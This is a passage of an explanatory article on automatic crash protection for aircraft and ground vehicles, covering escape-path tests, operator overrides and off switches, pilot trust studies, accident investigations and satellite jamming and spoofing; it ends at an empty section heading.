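Suppose the drone flies up a narrowing valley. After 4 seconds, the ridge ahead becomes too high to clear with a straight climb. After 9 seconds, a left turn would hit the valley wall. At 11 seconds, just before a right turn would hit it too, the computer turns the drone right. If the computer had checked only the straight climb, it would have intervened 7 seconds earlier, when the drone still had about 700 feet of usable valley ahead.

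This rule suits an operator who flies close to terrain on purpose, but the computer acts only after it has rejected every path except one. If the wind pushes the drone off that path, there may be no alternative.

The rule also works badly if the computer picks a path that only delays the crash. Trombetta's software chose the path with the longest time before impact and then stopped checking the terrain. He recommended that later versions keep checking during the escape, so the computer could switch if it found a better path.

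### Three or five paths for a heavy aircraft

Trombetta, a US Air Force major, tested his software in August and September 2015 in a project called Have ESCAPE. He used a Learjet whose flight controls could follow commands from a laptop and imitate other aircraft. The jet flew at about 15,000 feet, safely above the real ground, while the software shifted the jet's position on the map so it appeared to be flying towards a mountain.

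The three-path version could climb straight ahead or make a level turn to either side. The five-path version added a climbing turn to each side. For a climb, the jet pulled 2 g until its path rose at 15°. For a level turn, it banked at 60° and pulled 2 g, which at 310 knots gives a radius of about 1.5 km.

The software predicted each path about 31 seconds ahead, or roughly 5 km, 12.5 times a second. It surrounded the predicted aircraft with a bubble 300 feet in radius and counted a collision if any map point fell inside. The map points were about 295 feet apart, so a bubble with a radius of 100 feet could pass between them. In three of five runs at one test point with that smaller bubble, the software either missed the mountain or detected it only after the predicted aircraft had flown through it.

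In the main tests of the five-path version, the result depended heavily on the manoeuvre:

| Manoeuvre flown | Runs with data | Runs that cleared the virtual terrain | Clearance when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing turn | 17 | 17 | 47 to 373 ft |
| Straight climb | 12 | 1 | 251 ft |

This does not show that turning is safer than climbing straight ahead. The software commanded a g-force rather than a climb angle, and in the straight climbs the jet reached 15° but did not hold it. In the climbing turns, the software commanded slightly more g-force than necessary, and a limiter in the jet's controls held the angle at about 15°. The straight climbs might also have succeeded with the same limiter.

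The software also acted very late. In the five-path runs, the jet could have waited at most about 0.6 seconds longer and still missed the mountain. Needless interventions were therefore unlikely, but small errors in the climb were enough to cause a crash.

### Comparison with an optimal path

Suplisson developed a program that searches a continuous range of manoeuvres, rather than a short list, for the path that clears the terrain with the least control effort. In her simulations, this path needed gentler control or could start later than the best of five pre-planned manoeuvres.

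Trombetta ran her program from the points where his software had intervened. In all eight cases, the optimal path was a climb with at most a slight turn. His software had chosen the same general direction in four of them. In one of the other four, it made a hard level turn to the left, while the optimal path climbed and banked only 9° to the right, at no more than about 1.3 g.

In a simulation where the aircraft followed its commands exactly, the optimal path cleared the mountain by 300 feet every time. The real Learjet responded late and lost climb angle, so the comparison is better evidence about which direction to choose than about how much clearance an optimal system would achieve in flight.

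The optimal program was also too slow to run during a flight. The five-path software averaged 0.054 seconds per calculation on an ordinary laptop and never took more than 0.15 seconds.

Trombetta concluded that three paths were enough if all of them included a climb, the combination NASA had chosen for its drone. He would keep level turns available for military use, because climbing may expose an aircraft to other threats. He also warned that 15° is a steep climb for a heavily loaded aircraft. If the aircraft could manage only a shallower climb, the optimal path might involve more turning.

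### Escaping from a turn or a dive

The Have ESCAPE software could predict an escape only from straight and level flight at 310 knots. Gahan removed this limit in a follow-up project, Have MEDUSA, which used the same type of Learjet. His software recalculated five paths from the aircraft's current motion, so it could start an escape from a turn, climb or dive. It used the same control rules to predict the escape and to fly it, which avoided the mismatch in NASA's drone.

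The 30-second predictions were less accurate than the project required, but when the software updated them 12.5 times a second, the jet cleared the terrain in every case tested. Frequent updates matter because an aircraft at 220 knots travels about 370 feet in a second, more than the 200-foot safety buffer. At 12.5 updates a second, it travels about 30 feet between updates.

The software did not tend to intervene needlessly, and the crews liked how it returned control. However, the tests covered only one type of aircraft, and a loaded transport may respond more slowly.

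### A safety filter that builds its own map

A stored terrain map does not help a drone inside a building or among trees. Zhou, Papatheodorou and colleagues built a filter for a small drone that mapped its surroundings as it flew (*Control-Barrier-Aided Teleoperation with Visual-Inertial SLAM for Safe MAV Navigation in Complex Environments*, 2024). This was civilian research from the Technical University of Munich and Imperial College London.

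The drone used cameras, a depth sensor and a motion sensor to track its position and map the space around it in cells 5 cm wide, each marked as free, occupied or unknown. The filter treated unknown cells as unsafe because they might contain obstacles that the cameras had not yet recorded. As a result, the operator could not fly the drone backwards into an area it had never faced.

The operator commanded a series of positions, and six times a second the filter looked for the safe position nearest to the commanded one. Its barrier function measured the drone's margin, which was the distance to the edge of the free space and was negative outside it. In simulation, the filter let the predicted margin shrink by at most 45% per step, and it added 0.1 m to the minimum to allow for errors. A drone with a margin of 0.4 m therefore had to keep at least 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.1, or 0.32 m, at the next step.

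The team tested the filter in three simulated environments, with three trials in each:

| Result across nine simulated trials | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin in each trial | −0.50 to −0.15 m | 0.05 to 0.09 m |
| Time steps with an unsafe command | 11 to 88 per trial | 0 |

The software capped the margin at 0.50 m in either direction, so the worst command, with a margin of −0.50 m, may have gone further into unsafe space. With the filter, the drone stayed in free space, but the smallest margin in eight of the nine trials was 0.05 m, the width of one map cell.

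The researchers then flew a real drone, 80 cm across, through four arrangements of obstacles, with all the calculations running on board. The filter guided the drone over obstacles, through narrow gaps and under a small bridge without a collision. These flights show that the method can work on a real drone, but the paper gives no margins for them, so it is unclear how reliable the method is. The model also assumes obstacles do not move, and the team left outdoor tests to future work.

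### What small military drones do

Small military drones in 2025 and 2026 mostly use simpler protection, much of it inherited from civilian drones. The most basic is stabilisation. In a self-levelling mode, the stick sets how far the drone tilts, up to a fixed limit, and the drone levels itself when the operator lets go. Many skilled pilots prefer a mode in which the stick sets how fast the drone rotates. In this mode the drone stays tilted after the pilot releases the stick, and a novice can easily flip it over.

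Stabilisation keeps the drone under control but does not detect obstacles. The tilt limit also limits how hard the drone can brake, because a quadcopter slows down by tilting backwards. At a tilt of 35°, it can brake at about 6.9 m/s² without losing height, so it needs about 16 m to stop from 15 m/s. The simulated drone that Zhang and Khurshid used could brake at 35 m/s², which would take a tilt of about 74°.

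Altitude and area limits keep a drone inside a permitted space. They are easy to add because they need only the drone's position, but they don't necessarily keep it clear of the ground. If the software measures height from the launch point, a drone 50 m up will hit a hill that rises 60 m above that point.

Some camera drones can detect obstacles and stop or steer around them. The operator can usually switch this off, for example to fly through a window narrower than the required clearance. Many cheap drones that pilots fly using a video headset have no obstacle sensors, which add cost and weight.

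A one-way attack drone is meant to hit something, so its collision protection has to distinguish the collision the operator intends from all others. Without protection, the drone could hit a hill, a tree or the people who launched it, but protection that blocked every collision would also block the attack. One solution is to keep the protection on from launch until a person deliberately turns it off, and to turn it back on if that person calls off the attack. If it fails to come back on, the drone returns over friendly troops without collision protection.

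## Overrides, off switches and the operator's trust

A one-way attack drone needs an off switch for its collision protection because its purpose is to hit something. Operators of other military vehicles may also have good reasons to refuse the computer's help. The designer has to decide in advance who has the last word when the two disagree, and can choose from several arrangements:

| Design | What the operator can do | Military example |
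|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Nothing, because the computer caps every command | The F-16's limits on g and angle of attack |
| Soft limit | Pass the limit with a separate, deliberate action | The F/A-18 switch that releases extra g |
| Override | Break off an intervention that has already begun | The F-16 switch that interrupts the autopilot |
| Off switch | Disable the protection beforehand | The on-off setting of Auto GCAS |

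### Hard and soft limits

In an F-16, the stick sends electrical signals to a flight control computer, which moves the control surfaces. However hard the pilot pulls, the computer normally allows no more than about 9 g. It also caps the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because the aircraft could go out of control at higher angles. A hard limit makes sense here because a pilot has almost nothing to gain from losing control. It also lets the pilot pull as hard as possible in an emergency without watching the instruments.

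A hard limit protects only against the conditions it measures. In 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness at 8.4 g, which was within the aircraft's limit.

The F/A-18's computer has a soft limit that normally holds the aircraft to about 7.5 g, or less when it is heavy. According to the Navy's flight manual, the pilot can raise this limit by a third, to about 10 g, by pressing a paddle switch on the stick while the stick is almost fully back. The extra force may damage the airframe. In the earlier example of a 30° dive at 450 knots, an aircraft that reached its full g at once would lose about 370 feet of height at 7.5 g and about 270 feet at 10 g. A pilot with only 300 feet left would hit the ground without the override, so it is better to risk damaging the aircraft.

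The pilot has to do two things at once, so an accidental release is less likely than with a control that only gets stiffer near a hazard.

### Overrides and off switches

An operator uses an override after the computer has begun to act. In the F-16, the autopilot flies an Auto GCAS recovery, and a paddle switch on the stick interrupts the autopilot for as long as the pilot holds it. A pilot can also add to a recovery without cancelling it, as the student over Arizona did when he woke and pulled harder on the stick.

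An override is less useful when the intervention is late and brief. Auto GCAS starts its pull-up at most 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground. A pilot who takes a second to notice the manoeuvre, judge it wrong and cancel it has used most of that time, which leaves little to recover in if the judgement was mistaken. An override helps more when the intervention lasts, for example when the computer has stopped a ground vehicle in front of an obstacle and keeps it from moving.

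An off switch lets the operator disable the protection before any danger appears. Lyons and colleagues point out that pilots can turn Auto GCAS on or off during operations, so its value depends on whether they trust it enough to leave it on. The operator can decide calmly, but without knowing which flight will need the protection.

Some of the F-16's older warning systems offer settings between on and off. Suplisson describes one that lets the pilot set a minimum height above sea level and another that lets the pilot set a minimum height above the ground. A third, which warns of a descent after take-off, has no settings. It arms itself 300 feet above the runway and shuts down at 10,000 feet or after three minutes, whichever comes first. While armed, it sounds at most once, and only if the aircraft is sinking fast enough to be back at runway height within 30 seconds. Pilots rarely want to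 descend like that just after take-off, so they have little reason to want an off switch. Designers can make an off switch less necessary by having the protection intervene only when this is very unlikely to be a nuisance.

Designers also have to decide how long the protection stays off once someone switches it off. If the setting carries over to the next flight, a pilot may take off unprotected because of a choice somebody else made the day before. Turning the protection back on at every start avoids this, but an operator with a lasting reason to keep it off may forget to switch it off again.

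### The case for the operator

The onboard computer accounts for terrain, obstacles and the vehicle's motion, but usually not for the enemy. If a fighter pilot dives behind a ridge to escape a missile, an automatic pull-up would bring the aircraft back into view. A driver may have heard over the radio that the clear ground beside the track is mined, but the computer would steer onto it to avoid a fallen tree, because its sensors detect the tree and not the mines.

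The operator can also accept a scraped wing or a crushed bumper to survive. And the computer may be wrong about the obstacle. False data have led automatic systems to cause accidents, and in such cases an operator who can overrule the computer is the last safeguard.

The case for leaving authority with the operator is stronger in large aircraft, which carry at least two pilots. Suplisson reports this as one reason the US military had not fitted them with automatic recovery, since if one pilot does not notice the ground approaching, the other should. These aircraft also do not pull enough g to make a pilot lose consciousness. She accepts that a second pilot prevents some crashes, but fatal collisions with the ground still happen in crewed aircraft, typically when the crew has too much to do at once.

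### The case for automatic protection

The argument for operator authority depends on the operator using judgement. An unconscious pilot cannot do so, and a remote driver may be using good judgement but relying on an out-of-date image. Suplisson distinguishes warning systems from automatic ones on this basis, because only a warning system needs a pilot who can respond.

An override also needs a functioning person, but it does little harm when the pilot is unconscious, because nobody presses it. Disorientation is a harder case because the pilot is awake and can cancel the recovery by mistake. To a disoriented pilot, like the one in the F-22 over Alaska, the automatic roll back to level could feel like a roll upside down, and the pilot might confidently override it.

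A designer could require the pilot to hold the override down rather than tap it, so that the recovery resumes as soon as the pilot lets go. This helps only if the pilot realises in time that overriding the recovery was a mistake. Removing the override would protect a disoriented pilot, but would also leave pilots unable to stop a recovery based on false data.

### A driver under fire

Suppose a driver takes an armoured truck down a walled lane, comes under fire and finds a wooden gate blocking the way. The laser scanner detects a solid surface, so the safety filter brakes and the truck stops 1 m short. The driver estimates a 20% chance that a rocket will destroy the truck if it stays there, and a 5% chance that breaking through the gate will destroy it, so breaking through carries a quarter of the risk. But the filter's calculation includes only the risk from hitting the gate, so it treats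 stopping as risk-free and keeps the brakes on.

With a hard limit, the driver can only reverse, perhaps towards the enemy. With an override, the driver can cancel the stop, but the truck has already lost its speed. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² over the last metre, it reaches the gate at only 2 m/s, with one twenty-fifth of the energy it would have had at 10 m/s. It may bounce off, and the driver then has to back up and try again. A soft limit works better here, because a driver who acts before the filter applies the brakes can keep the truck's speed. If the protection was already off, the truck breaks through without delay, but it is also unprotected at the next bend.

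If a blast knocks the driver unconscious with one foot on the accelerator and the protection is off, the truck drives into the gate and anything behind it. The hard limit stops the truck. The soft limit also stops it, provided that a slumped body cannot trigger the release. A slumped body could trigger a release that only requires pressing the pedal harder, but probably not one that requires pressing a button while releasing the pedal and pushing it down again.

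The driver might also be remote, with video that is half a second old. When the driver releases the limit to push through a gate, the video may not yet show a soldier who has just run in front of it. The truck's own sensors can detect the soldier, so the release should apply to the gate and not to anything that appears afterwards. This requires software that can distinguish the gate from the soldier, probably by learned perception. With a simple laser scanner, the designer can limit only how fast the truck may go after a release and how long the release lasts.

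A soft limit with a deliberate release therefore handles these three cases better than the other designs, but its safeguards have drawbacks. A speed cap of 5 m/s would reduce the energy of a mistaken collision to a quarter of that at 10 m/s, but might leave the truck too slow to break the gate. A two-action release protects against an accidental press, but slows the driver down under fire.

### Warnings that Navy pilots switched off

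Operators also switch off protection because it annoys them, as Navy pilots did when they disabled their first ground proximity warning system before take-off. Its needless warnings had "eroded pilot confidence", according to a description that Suplisson quotes.

A pilot who silences a false warning in a valley loses protection only in that valley. If false warnings lead the pilot to disable the system on the ground instead, the pilot loses protection for the whole flight, including over level terrain, where the Navy's system worked adequately.

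A system that intervenes earlier can save fewer aircraft if pilots switch it off more often. Suppose a cautious system would prevent 99 of 100 crashes if it were always on, but pilots switch it off on 30% of flights. If every flight is equally dangerous, it prevents about 69. Suppose a second system acts later and would prevent only 90, but pilots switch it off on just 2% of flights. It prevents about 88.

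Airline crews had a different experience with similar technology. US regulators required ground proximity warnings on large commercial aircraft in 1974. According to figures Suplisson cites, crashes of airworthy aircraft into the ground fell from about nine a year in the seven years before the rule to about four a year afterwards. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of other improvements in those years. Airliners seldom fly close to the ground except near airports, so their crews probably had fewer false warnings and less reason to silence the system.

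### Interviews with 15 test pilots

Auto GCAS takes control away from the pilot, so its developers worried that pilots would reject it as well. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reports that Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, led a study of trust in the system from 2012 to 2014 with NASA and the Air Force Flight Test Center.

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues gave 15 test pilots an online questionnaire and then interviewed them for 20 to 60 minutes each. The researchers looked for recurring themes in the transcripts instead of testing a prediction. The pilots were 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65. All had flown with Auto GCAS, and half had worked with it for at least two and a half years. The researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots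 at conferences and meals to learn how they talked about their work.

Pilots came to trust Auto GCAS mainly because it rarely activated falsely. They said it did not act sooner than they would have. By contrast, the cartoon paper clip that used to interrupt people at their computers annoyed them because it had "zero shared intent with its users", according to Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, quoted by Air University.

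Lyons and colleagues found three other influences on the pilots' trust. The pilots had seen the system work reliably in tests. The wings-level, 5-g pull-up was familiar because it matched their training. Converging chevrons on the head-up display also let them anticipate a recovery.

Pilots' trust also depended on who developed the system and what others told them about it. Most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the system's engineers and managers, and some trusted Auto GCAS more for that reason before they had flown with it. They were more likely to believe in a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it than when a manager or engineer did. Rumours reduced trust. One rumour about a crash held that the system did not work, but the aircraft had not carried it.

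Eleven pilots marked on a graph how their trust in the system compared with its capability, both at first and later. They tended to start with too little trust and end with slightly less than the system's capability warranted. Koltai and colleagues attribute this to a "healthy skepticism" that test pilots learn in training. But the pilots rated both trust and capability themselves, and had to remember their first impressions, so the graph cannot show that their final level of trust was correct.

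The researchers also asked how much automation the pilots would accept, on a scale from 1 to 10. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues report that 65% chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. Of 15 Auto GCAS engineers, 80% chose the same level, and the researchers conclude that the engineers understood what pilots needed. But only 46% of the engineers picked level 7 when asked to guess the pilots' answer, so the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the similar percentages suggest.

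At level 7, the person cannot veto the action beforehand. That is a striking choice for fighter pilots to make, but they were judging a system they could turn off. Their answers do not show whether they would have accepted it without an off switch.

Some pilots thought that Auto GCAS would benefit their colleagues but that they were too competent to need it themselves, an attitude that could still lead them to leave it off. Some decision makers believed that good pilots do not crash, so the programme's supporters presented the system as improving combat ability as well as safety.

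These pilots had helped test the system, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have made them more favourable to it. The interviews also took place before the Air Force put Auto GCAS on its operational F-16s in 2014.

### What operational pilots thought

The next study examined Auto GCAS in service. Lachance describes a four-year plan to visit F-16 pilots at bases including Hill and Shaw in the United States, Aviano in Italy, and Kunsan and Osan in South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results. In semi-structured interviews, which cover set topics but allow follow-up questions, the researchers asked pilots how their opinions of the system had formed and changed, what stories they had heard about it, how well they understood it and whether it affected their flying.

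Pilots generally received Auto GCAS well and, in the researchers' judgement, trusted it to an appropriate degree. Reports of lives saved strengthened their trust. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware rather than the system itself. This helps the system's reputation survive a fault, but a failed navigation unit still leaves the pilot without its protection.

The researchers were surprised to hear that automatic recoveries did not damage pilots' reputations. This matters because a pilot who expected ridicule after a recovery would have a reason to switch the system off.

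A separate online survey of 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots linked trust to the pilot's own characteristics, what the pilot had learned about the system, and the situation. Earlier research on trust in automation, mostly in laboratories, had found much the same influences.

Another analysis, also based on survey answers from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, tested a model of why people adopt a technology. Pilots who considered Auto GCAS useful were much more likely to use it. How easy they found it to use was only moderately correlated with how useful they thought it was. This suggests that the Air Force would gain more by showing pilots what the system can do than by simplifying its controls. But the survey cannot establish whether the belief or the use came first, since pilots who keep the system on have more opportunity to find it useful.

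### Would pilots fly closer to the ground?

Too much trust is also dangerous, because pilots who believe that Auto GCAS will always save them may fly lower or more aggressively and treat a safety system as a combat tool. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having it would change the way they flew. One said that it had already made him more comfortable when flying lower.

A more specific worry is that a pilot could use the chevrons as a gauge and fly with the points almost touching. Pilots who tested the system during its development typically wanted the chevrons off by default because they might encourage risky flying, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted them on. Supporters argued that the chevrons let pilots make their own recovery before the computer acts. Ho and colleagues later found that the chevrons could change how in-service F-16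 pilots flew.

These are reports and opinions, and none of the studies measured whether pilots flew lower. Koltai and colleagues proposed measuring this in a simulator by giving only some pilots the chevrons and comparing each group's altitude with its altitude on earlier flights. The Navy office that manages ground warnings for its aircraft tells pilots that these are "safety-backup systems, NOT performance aids", as Suplisson quotes it.

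A rough calculation shows how riskier flying would affect the number of crashes. Suppose there would be 100 crashes without Auto GCAS, that the system prevents 98% of them when it is working, and that it is off or on standby for 10% of the flying. About 12 crashes remain, ten of them while the system is not working. If pilots then take more risks and dangerous situations become twice as common, the total rises to about 24. That is still far fewer than 100, but 20 of them happen while the system is not working. Pilots who fly lower because of the protection therefore need a very clear sign when it is absent.

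The same problem could arise on the ground. Operators in the MIT barrel study trusted the vehicle more when it shared the steering, although its sensors still had a blind spot.

### What policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, concerns the use of force rather than driving. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. That definition does not include steering or braking, and the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms.

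For armed vehicles, the directive requires the interface to give trained operators clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. This requirement does not determine whether a driver may cancel an emergency stop. A vehicle that always responds to the driver's accelerator and one that can override it could both meet the directive, as long as a person exercises the required judgement over firing.

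Driving interventions can affect where a shot lands, even though the driving software has no part in choosing targets. If a vehicle swerves to avoid a ditch just as its operator fires, the movement may throw off the aim, and the shot may hit something that nobody chose as a target. An armed vehicle may therefore need to delay the shot during an intervention.

The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024, is broader because it covers AI in general, not only weapons. It implements the ministry's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for clearly established human responsibility and clearly defined means of human control. The policy would cover a filter that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles. A pull-up based only on fixed rules and physics, such as Auto GCAS's, might not count as AI, although it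 takes more control from the operator than many learned systems do.

The British principle requires a project team to decide who is responsible and how a person exercises control. A hard limit could meet this requirement if a named official approves the limit and accepts the risk. A soft limit could also meet it if the operator takes responsibility for each override. The designers, the safety authorities and the commanders who will use the vehicle still have to choose between the two.

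### Who answers for a crash

Shared control makes responsibility harder to assign because the vehicle may carry out a command that neither the operator nor the computer gave. In the earlier blending example, the operator steers 8° left, the computer calculates 4° right, and the vehicle steers 5° left. If the vehicle needed to steer at least 6° left to clear a wall, the operator's command would have avoided the crash. The fault then lies in the computer's command or in how the designer combined the two commands, even though the operator was holding the wheel.

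When an operator deliberately overrides a correct intervention, an investigator can examine that decision, including whether enemy fire justified it. If a unit routinely drives with the protection off, the investigator also has to ask who allowed that and whether false alarms had made it necessary. It would be unfair to blame operators for a correction they could neither detect nor cancel.

American law on compensation does not depend on how much control the computer had. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members from suing the government for injuries that arise from their service. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash blamed the design of the escape hatch. The Court ruled that a contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications,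 the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about but the government did not.

A fixed 5-g pull-up would meet this test fairly easily, because the government can approve the exact manoeuvre. A neural network is more difficult, because the government might approve an acceptable error rate without specifying what the network should do in front of a particular wall, and a court would have to decide whether that was precise enough. These rulings also concern only who pays, so a military investigation can still find an operator, a commander or a maintenance crew at fault.

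Any such finding depends on what the vehicle recorded. A useful record includes the operator's command, the computer's command, the command that reached the actuators, and the state of the override and off switch, all timestamped. If the vehicle in the blending example stored only its final steering angle, the record would show 5° left. An investigator could conclude that the operator steered too little, when the operator had steered far enough to miss the wall.

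## How the protection fails and how it is tested

Crash protection can miss a hazard or react to one that does not exist. It can also work from wrong data about the vehicle's own motion. Even when its calculations are right, the operator may misunderstand what the computer is controlling.

### Hazards missing from the map

On 3 February 1998, a US Marine Corps EA-6B jet flying low through the Italian Alps cut the cable of a ski gondola near Cavalese, killing all 20 people in the cabin. The crew's American map did not show the cableway. The jet had no automatic protection, but even the F-16's Auto GCAS would probably not have prevented the collision. Its map gives one height roughly every 90 metres, and a terrain survey is unlikely to record a thin cable. The survey behind that map dates from February 2000, so it leaves out masts and towers built since.

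*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a way to certify such systems for light civil aircraft. It lists management of the terrain database as a separate safety issue. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, published the proposal, but it is not FAA policy.

Live sensors can detect new obstacles but have gaps of their own, such as the blind spot around the MIT vehicle. The operator usually gets no sign of a gap, because the computer does nothing both when it has checked the path and found it clear and when it has failed to detect an obstacle such as a cable.

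### Interventions without a hazard

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight control computers pushed the nose down. One of its three air data units had sent false spikes in the angle-of-attack data, and the computers reacted as if the wing were about to stall. The dive threw unbelted passengers against the ceiling and injured more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the computers could ignore a single spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through.

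The crew had plenty of height in which to recover. Near the ground, the same intervention could have destroyed the aircraft.

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* warns that repeated needless pull-ups could distract or disorient the pilot, and both conditions can lead to crashes. A ground vehicle that brakes needlessly may be hit from behind. Suppose a safety filter mistakes dust for a wall and brakes a truck at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s. If the driver of a second truck 8 m behind takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, the second truck needs 10 m more than the first to stop, so it hits the first.

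### Wrong data about the vehicle's own motion

Two F-35A accidents show how quickly a pilot can lose an aircraft when its software has wrong data about the aircraft itself. Both involved the flight control system, not crash avoidance. The flight control system turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces.

The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) covers an F-35 accident at Hill Air Force Base, Utah, on 19 October 2022. The F-35's control software uses a mathematical model to predict how the aircraft will respond to each movement of its control surfaces. The model needs accurate values for speed, angle of attack and sideslip, which depend on pressure probes on both sides of the aircraft.

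The aircraft was the third of four coming in to land. It was 3,000 to 4,000 feet behind the one in front, although the rules required 9,000 feet in that day's light wind, and it flew into the turbulent wake. The turbulence disturbed the probes for three seconds. The software stopped using the left probe, then repeatedly stopped and resumed using the right one, switching between its main and backup sources each time.

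The software added a correction to the model at every switch so that the control surfaces would not jump. A correction normally fades over four seconds, but the switches came faster than that and the corrections added up. If each switch added an error of 10° that faded evenly over that time, 5° would remain two seconds after a single switch. Five switches half a second apart would produce an error of 37.5° right after the last one.

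In the real aircraft, the predicted flight conditions differed from the actual ones by more than 40°, so the software moved the control surfaces in ways that did not suit the aircraft's motion. The pilot selected full afterburner to climb away, but the aircraft swung sideways and rolled sharply to the left. He ejected about 200 feet above the ground, nine seconds after entering the turbulence, and had minor injuries. Air Combat Command valued the aircraft at about $166.3 million.

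The software in both the Airbus and the F-35 could smooth out one brief disturbance but not several in quick succession.

Investigators found that the F-35's air data hardware had worked and that the flight control system "operated as designed". The fault therefore lay in the design, and testing each part against its specification could have missed it. When they reproduced the probe failures in a simulator without turbulence, the simulated aircraft went out of control every time. The harder the pilot tried to regain control, the more violently the aircraft lost it. The simulator does not reproduce the F-35A exactly, but this result suggests that an operator cannot always overpower faulty software.

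The second accident happened at Eielson Air Force Base, Alaska, on 28 January 2025. According to the Air Force's accident report, water in the hydraulic fluid froze and jammed the nose wheel at an angle. The pilot spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with Lockheed Martin engineers and made two touch-and-go landings to try to straighten the wheel. Ice then kept the main landing gear from extending fully, and the sensors that detect weight on the wheels indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, so the software switched to its rules for ground operation in flight. The pilot could no longer control the aircraft and ejected.

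In both aircraft, the pilot's commands could reach the control surfaces only through software that was using false data. The pilots could not switch that software off, because an F-35 cannot fly without it. An F-16 flies normally with Auto GCAS off, so crash protection can turn itself off when its data are doubtful. The FAA VAIL Project's design, for example, disables itself if it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude. This is safe only if the system can detect the error. At Eielson, comparing the data with the aircraft's height above the runway might have revealed the error.

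### Confusion over who controls what

On 25 April 2006, a US border patrol Predator B, an unarmed relative of the MQ-9 Reaper drone, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot accidentally shut off the fuel. The pilot's console had locked up, so he transferred control to the camera operator's console beside it. A lever there that had been adjusting the camera now controlled the engine, and it was set to cut off the fuel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had not followed the checklist for the transfer.

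The drone carried out a valid command that nobody meant to give. Software that blocked the transfer between consoles until their levers matched could have prevented this, but better obstacle sensors would not have.

Operators can misjudge whether the protection is available or acting. A driver may head towards a wall expecting the vehicle to brake, unaware that the protection is on standby. A remote operator may see the vehicle turn, mistake a correct intervention for a steering fault, and steer against it. A display that shows whether the protection is available and whether it is acting helps prevent both mistakes, but only if the operator has time to look at it.

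### Fighters lost with Auto GCAS on board

The FAA VAIL Project says that no F-16 has flown into the ground under control in the more than eight years since the Air Force installed Auto GCAS. This claim cannot cover every F-16, because in April 2018 Major Stephen Del Bagno of the Thunderbirds display team lost consciousness under high g and died when his F-16 hit the ground in Nevada. The crash contradicts the claim only if Auto GCAS was on board and switched on. A display team would have a reason to switch it off, because its pilots dive towards the ground on purpose.

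Auto GCAS also cannot prevent a crash if the aircraft no longer responds to commands. F-35s began receiving the system in 2019, so the aircraft lost at Hill and Eielson probably had it. But an automatic pull-up uses the same control surfaces as the pilot, and those were no longer responding correctly. The Hill aircraft was also about to land, and a system that treated the runway as a hazard would prevent landing.

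In a third kind of failure, the system loses the data it needs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that an F-16 took off from Kunsan Air Base on 11 December 2023 and, in poor weather, lost both its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit and the backup. The pilot ejected without serious injury, and the crash destroyed the $28 million aircraft.

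Auto GCAS cannot locate the aircraft on the map or determine which way is up without satellite and inertial data. A pilot in cloud may therefore lose the automatic protection and the instruments needed to avoid the ground manually at the same time.

### Jammed and false satellite positions

An enemy can cause part of the same problem by jamming the satellite receiver. The inertial unit then tracks position by adding up the aircraft's accelerations and rotations, but its error grows. A typical aircraft unit drifts by about one nautical mile an hour, or roughly 300 metres in ten minutes. On a 30° mountainside, a sideways error of 300 metres makes the estimated ground height wrong by about 570 feet, which is the nuisance budget's whole allowance for error in a 30° dive at 450 knots.

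The F-16 puts Auto GCAS on standby when its position data become too inaccurate, so jamming can disable the protection. Pilots often fly low to avoid enemy radar and missiles, so they may lose the protection when they are most at risk of hitting the ground.

False satellite signals are harder to handle. An attacker imitates the satellites' signals so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. The receiver may still report high accuracy when that position is a kilometre off. A monitor that checks only the reported accuracy would leave Auto GCAS on, and the computer would compare the recovery path with the wrong terrain.

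The computer can check the satellite position against the position from the inertial unit. A sudden jump of a kilometre is easy to detect because no aircraft can move that way. But a shift of half a metre per second looks much like normal inertial drift, yet it adds up to 300 metres in ten minutes. Encrypted military signals are much harder to forge, although an attacker can record real signals and retransmit them after a delay.

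A radar altimeter provides an independent check of the aircraft's position. Its measured height above the ground, added to the ground height on the map, should equal the aircraft's altitude. A mismatch would soon reveal a false position over mountains. The check would not work over a plain, where the ground has the same height everywhere, but a sideways error also matters less there.

False satellite signals do not affect a ground vehicle's laser scanner, which measures obstacles relative to the vehicle, but they do affect any boundary that exists only on a map. Suppose a truck 2.5 m wide drives down the middle of a 4 m lane through a minefield. It has 0.75 m of clear ground on each side, so a 1 m sideways error in its estimated position would lead its wheels out of the lane.

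### Measuring protection and nuisance separately

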